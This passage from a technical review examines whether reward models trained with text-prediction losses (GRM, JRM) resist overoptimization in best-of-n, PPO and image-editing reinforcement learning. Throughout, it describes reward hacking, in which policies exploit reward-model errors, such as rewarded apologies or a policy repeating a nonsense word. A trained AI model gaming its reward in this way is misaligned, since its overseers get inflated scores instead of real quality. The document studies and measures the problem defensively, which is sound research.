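Suppose a reward model gives far too high a score to one response in a hundred. Its benchmark accuracy would hardly suffer. But if a developer samples 405 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 98% chance that the sample contains at least one of these overscored responses, and the developer will usually keep one of those. Reinforcement learning is worse because it makes such responses more common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally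 learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, which the policy then exploited. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to look for bad responses with high scores, and it found them even for Nemotron 340B, a very large reward model.

### GRM in best-of-n sampling

Yang and colleagues tested GRM with a gold reward model in place of human judges, a method Gao and colleagues had used. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. It labelled 20,000 pairs, which were used to train GRM and the baselines. Gemma 2B then generated up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and the gold model scored the response that each reward model rated highest.

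For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the starting model is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 5.0 at n = 405. At that point the 7-billion-parameter GRM had raised the average gold score by about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ranking-only baseline. If the gold scores are on the usual Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 1.0 means that the gold model would prefer GRM's pick about 73% of the time. The baseline's gold score stopped improving at a divergence of about 4, or roughly 147 responses per prompt, even though its own score kept rising. GRM's gold score was still going up at 405.

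Resistance to overoptimization can explain at most part of this gain. In Gao and colleagues' formula, $d(a - bd)$, a curve that peaks at 0.5 when the divergence is 4 (so $d = 2$) has $a = 0.5$. With no overoptimization at all ($b = 0$), that curve would reach only 0.5 × √5, or 1.12, at n = 405. GRM reached 1.5, so it must also have picked better responses before overoptimization set in. The numbers are rough, but GRM seems to have been more accurate as well as harder to exploit. Protecting the backbone could produce both effects, but so could anything else that improves accuracy, possibly including GRM's larger scalar head.

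### GRM in PPO

Gemma 2B was then trained with PPO against the same reward models for one pass over 20,000 prompts. The gold score and the reward both rose with GRM, but with the baselines the gold score started to fall early in training while the reward kept rising.

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the resulting policies on 100 prompts, with the two responses in random order:

| Backbone of both reward models | GRM's policy wins | Tie | Ranking-only policy wins |
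|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 68% | 5% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 73% | 6% | 21% |

With 100 prompts, a 41-point lead has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the direction of the result is fairly reliable.

The size of the lead is less so, because PPO ran with no KL penalty. This is a severe test, and some policies did badly in the published examples. In one, a user asked how to get a simple kite into the air. The policy trained with the ranking-only baseline summarized the conversation and advised the user to research wind conditions. The policy trained with the lowest score from an ensemble of three reward models repeated a nonsense word until it reached the length limit. That ensemble had done comparatively well in best-of-n, which only selects among responses from the starting model. GRM's policy gave instructions for launching the kite.

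A developer would normally add a penalty or some other restraint. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), training without one usually improved only modestly on the starting model. A normal penalty might therefore have helped the ranking-only policy a lot and reduced GRM's lead. The choice of policy also matters. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that ordinary PPO drove Gemma 2 9B's win rate to zero, while Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with no evident collapse. GRM's developers trained only Gemma 2B, an early 2024 model.

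Neither judge is ideal. The gold model has the same Mistral backbone as the larger reward models it was judging, so it may make the same errors. GPT-4o avoids that problem, but language models used as judges often favour longer answers, and the win rates don't control for length.

Another result suggests that single PPO runs may be unreliable. The reward model trained with label smoothing did worse than the other baselines in both best-of-n and PPO, with a gold score that fell rapidly. But if the code contains the apparent misprint in the published formula, this model is almost the same as the ranking-only baseline, and much of the gap between them would be due to chance.

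### Flipped labels

Real preference data contain many wrong labels, so GRM's developers repeated the experiments after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 25% of the training pairs. If the gold model is certain that A is better than B, a reward model trained on these labels should give A only a 75% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a score gap of ln 3, or 1.10. A larger gap means the reward model is overconfident, and it can fit the flipped pairs only by memorizing them.

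With a quarter of the preference labels now wrong, most of the baselines overoptimized more severely than before. GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and didn't fall much afterwards, in both best-of-n and PPO. This is some of the better evidence for the protective view. Training the model to predict the preferred response can't reveal which labels are wrong, but it can make the backbone less likely to overfit individual pairs.

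In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) found a similar accuracy benefit when they flipped 25% of the labels. With 40,000 pairs, GRM beat the ranking-only baseline on Unified-Feedback by 5.1 points with Gemma 2B and 3.9 with the newer Gemma 2 2B. With 400,000 pairs, the gain was 5.8 points for the older model and only 0.7 for the newer one. They didn't run PPO with GRM.

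### Other teams' tests of GRM

Other teams have retrained GRM alongside a ranking-only baseline on newer backbones. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used GRM's text loss as a baseline for a generative reward model, and Duan and colleagues used it as a baseline for a scalar model with sparse features. The table shows how many points of accuracy the text loss added when each team trained on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback with unaltered labels.

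| Backbone | Team | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Yang and colleagues | +1.1 | +6.4 | +2.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Duan and colleagues | +2.3 | +1.8 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wang and colleagues | +3.4 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Wang and colleagues | −2.7 | −3.7 | −1.6 |

The Llama 3.1 8B results are a real success for GRM, since a gain of 3.3 points on RewardBench's roughly 3,000 pairs is more than sampling error would usually produce. The 3-billion-parameter model lost on all three tests, each time within the margin of error. That reward model was probably somewhat worse, whether because of the text loss or an unlucky training run. Wang and colleagues don't report their text weight, and a poor choice could have caused the losses.

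GRM's most impressive original accuracy result, its large gain on HHH-Alignment, is much smaller on Gemma 2. The text loss also didn't stop the older Gemma model from favouring style over content. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the worse response is longer and better formatted, Duan and colleagues measured 32.0% accuracy for GRM and 33.6% for the ranking-only baseline, both far below chance. A policy trained against either one could earn a higher reward just by writing longer responses.

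Wang and colleagues went on to train Llama 3.1 8B with PPO, this time with a KL penalty. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to a standard set of responses:

| Reward model | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 4.56 | 3.08 |
| Scalar with GRM's text loss | 5.32 | 4.13 |
| Ordinary generative | 6.75 | 5.80 |
| GRAM | 12.63 | 11.12 |

Training against GRM's reward improved slightly on the starting model, and the improvement remained after controlling for length. But the comparison doesn't include a reward model trained only on ranking, so we can't tell whether GRM's text loss helped. GRM does look like a weak choice in this comparison next to GRAM, which first learns to write pairs of responses and then learns to identify the better one.

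The most informative outside experiment may be in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, which adopted GRM's method without setting out to test it. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with GRM's text loss at three sizes, with four repetitions, and found them about as accurate as standard ones on their test set. They then collected the responses that a policy wrote during PPO and checked whether the reward model agreed with a gold model when comparing each response with the starting model's answer to the same prompt.

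The reward model trained with the text loss agreed 75.9% of the time when the response contained only tokens that were plausible given the preference data, but only 58.1% of the time when it contained others. Responses with implausible tokens became more common as training went on. So the text loss had not made the reward model reliable on unfamiliar responses, where it should help most if the protective view is right. We don't have a figure for a ranking-only model on the same responses, and it might have been even lower.

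Dai and colleagues' solution was to keep the language head and use it during PPO to estimate which tokens the preference data support. The policy gets a low value for choosing any other token. This is a practical reason to keep the head after training, although the head then affects what the policy learns.

Other regularizers can also make a reward model more robust. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that training a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases made it more robust to other kinds of rewording, and that policies optimized against it produced better outputs. GRM's robustness is therefore weak evidence that predicting text has a benefit that other regularizers lack, even if protection explains that robustness.

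### JRM as a reward for image editing

JRM's developers used it to train the image editor OmniGen2 with a method called Flow-GRPO. The editor starts from noise and produces an image in 20 steps, with some randomness added so that the same instruction leads to different edits. It makes 12 edits per instruction, and the reward model scores each one. The advantage of edit $i$ is then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

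where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 12 scores. Training makes the steps that led to a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Dividing by $\sigma$ can magnify the reward model's mistakes, a problem that *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes for language models. Suppose 11 edits are equally good and get the same score, while a twelfth gets a higher score by mistake. The twelfth edit's advantage is √11, or about 3.3, and each of the others gets about −0.3. These advantages are the same whatever the size of the mistake, so a reward model needs to be right about small differences as well as obvious ones.

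Yang and colleagues repeated the training with reward models that had learned from different texts. The table shows how much OmniGen2 improved on two editing benchmarks, where it started at 6.42 out of 10 and 3.44 out of 5.

| Text that the reward model learned to predict | GEdit-Bench | ImageEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (ranking-only baseline) | +0.82 | +0.23 |
| Shuffled critiques | +0.49 | +0.15 |
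| Captions | +0.89 | +0.32 |
| Score-matched critiques (JRM) | +1.00 | +0.50 |

The reward models rank in the same order as they do for benchmark accuracy. On GEdit-Bench, the ranking-only baseline achieved 82% of JRM's gain, so most of the improvement came from having a decent reward model at all. On ImageEdit-Bench, the baseline achieved less than half of JRM's gain. Even the reward model trained on shuffled critiques improved the editor, although many of its judgments were wrong.

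JRM beat the baseline on GEdit-Bench by about as much in instruction following (7.75 against 7.50) as in visual quality (8.14 against 7.91), as one would hope from critiques that covered both. The developers don't report the same breakdown for captions, which should help less with visual quality if their content is what matters.

On GEdit-Bench, the gains are about what accuracy alone would predict. Training JRM with no text instead of shuffled critiques, and with score-matched critiques instead of no text, each raised the editor's score by about 0.03 per point of accuracy gained on EditReward-Bench. The critiques seem to have made JRM more accurate, but no more robust than its accuracy would suggest. On ImageEdit-Bench, the second change raised the editor's score more than six times as much per point as the first, so the critiques may have helped there in a way that EditReward-Bench doesn't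 measure.

### How far to trust JRM's lead

Yang and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with three random seeds, but only for JRM. The average gains were 0.95 on GEdit-Bench and 0.48 on ImageEdit-Bench, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.04. Three runs are few, so the range in which a fourth would probably fall is wide:

| Benchmark | 95% range for another JRM run | Ranking-only | Captions | Shuffled critiques |
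|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEdit-Bench | +0.65 to +1.25 | Inside | Inside | Below |
| ImageEdit-Bench | +0.28 to +0.68 | Below | Inside | Below |

If the other reward models' results vary as much as JRM's, the advantage over ranking-only training is fairly convincing on ImageEdit-Bench but not on GEdit-Bench. The gap between critiques and captions could be chance on both benchmarks. This gap is the main evidence from reinforcement learning that the model learns more from evaluation than from description, so two more runs with captions would have been well worth the compute. The reward model trained on critiques written without the scores would have made a fairer comparison with captions, but the developers never used it for reinforcement learning. The seeds also don't measure variation between training runs of the reward model itself.

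On a stronger editor, UniRef-Image-Edit, JRM's gains shrank to 0.12 and 0.08. An editor that starts at 7.46 has less room to improve than one that starts at 6.42, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to detect. There was no ranking-only run on this editor, so it is unclear how much of the gain, if any, came from the critique loss. JRM with the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B backbone raised OmniGen2's scores by 0.92 and 0.37, compared with 0.77 and 0.19 for EditReward, but this comparison also lacked a matched baseline.

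JRM's reward and the GEdit-Bench score rose together during training, which is a good sign. But this was a milder test than GRM's because training included a KL penalty (with a coefficient of 0.04). The JRM paper also doesn't show whether the ranking-only baseline's reward and benchmark score diverged under the same conditions. JRM led to a better editor, but it is unclear whether its reward would keep tracking the benchmark score under more optimization.

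The grading may also be biased. Both editing benchmarks use multimodal language models as graders, usually OpenAI's GPT models, and OpenAI's GPT-5 also wrote JRM's critiques. If these models share preferences that people don't have, JRM could have learned some of them and passed them on to the editor. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because JRM is also more accurate on human preferences. A blind comparison by human judges would settle the question and wouldn't need many images.

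### Does reading critiques protect against overoptimization?

If a critique gives its full benefit only when it is used in scoring, reward models that write critiques before scoring should withstand optimization better than those that don't. CLoud's gains in best-of-16 were small (1.8 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.9 at 70 billion), but choosing among 16 responses is only weak optimization against a reward model.

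*GRAM-R²* (2025) reports a stronger result with PPO. When models were trained against the baseline reward models, their scores from a separate "oracle" reward model began to fall early in training. Training against GRAM-R², which writes out its reasoning, reduced this problem, and the paper gives the reasoning as one cause.

GRAM's results give reason to doubt how much GRAM-R²'s reasoning contributed. GRAM gives its verdict in a single token, with no critique, and the oracle score still rose throughout PPO. Both models compare each new response with a reference response, which scalar baselines don't see, and this comparison may itself make the reward harder to exploit. To isolate the effect of reasoning, a researcher would have to run PPO with GRAM-R² twice, once with reasoning and once without, and compare when the oracle scores begin to fall.
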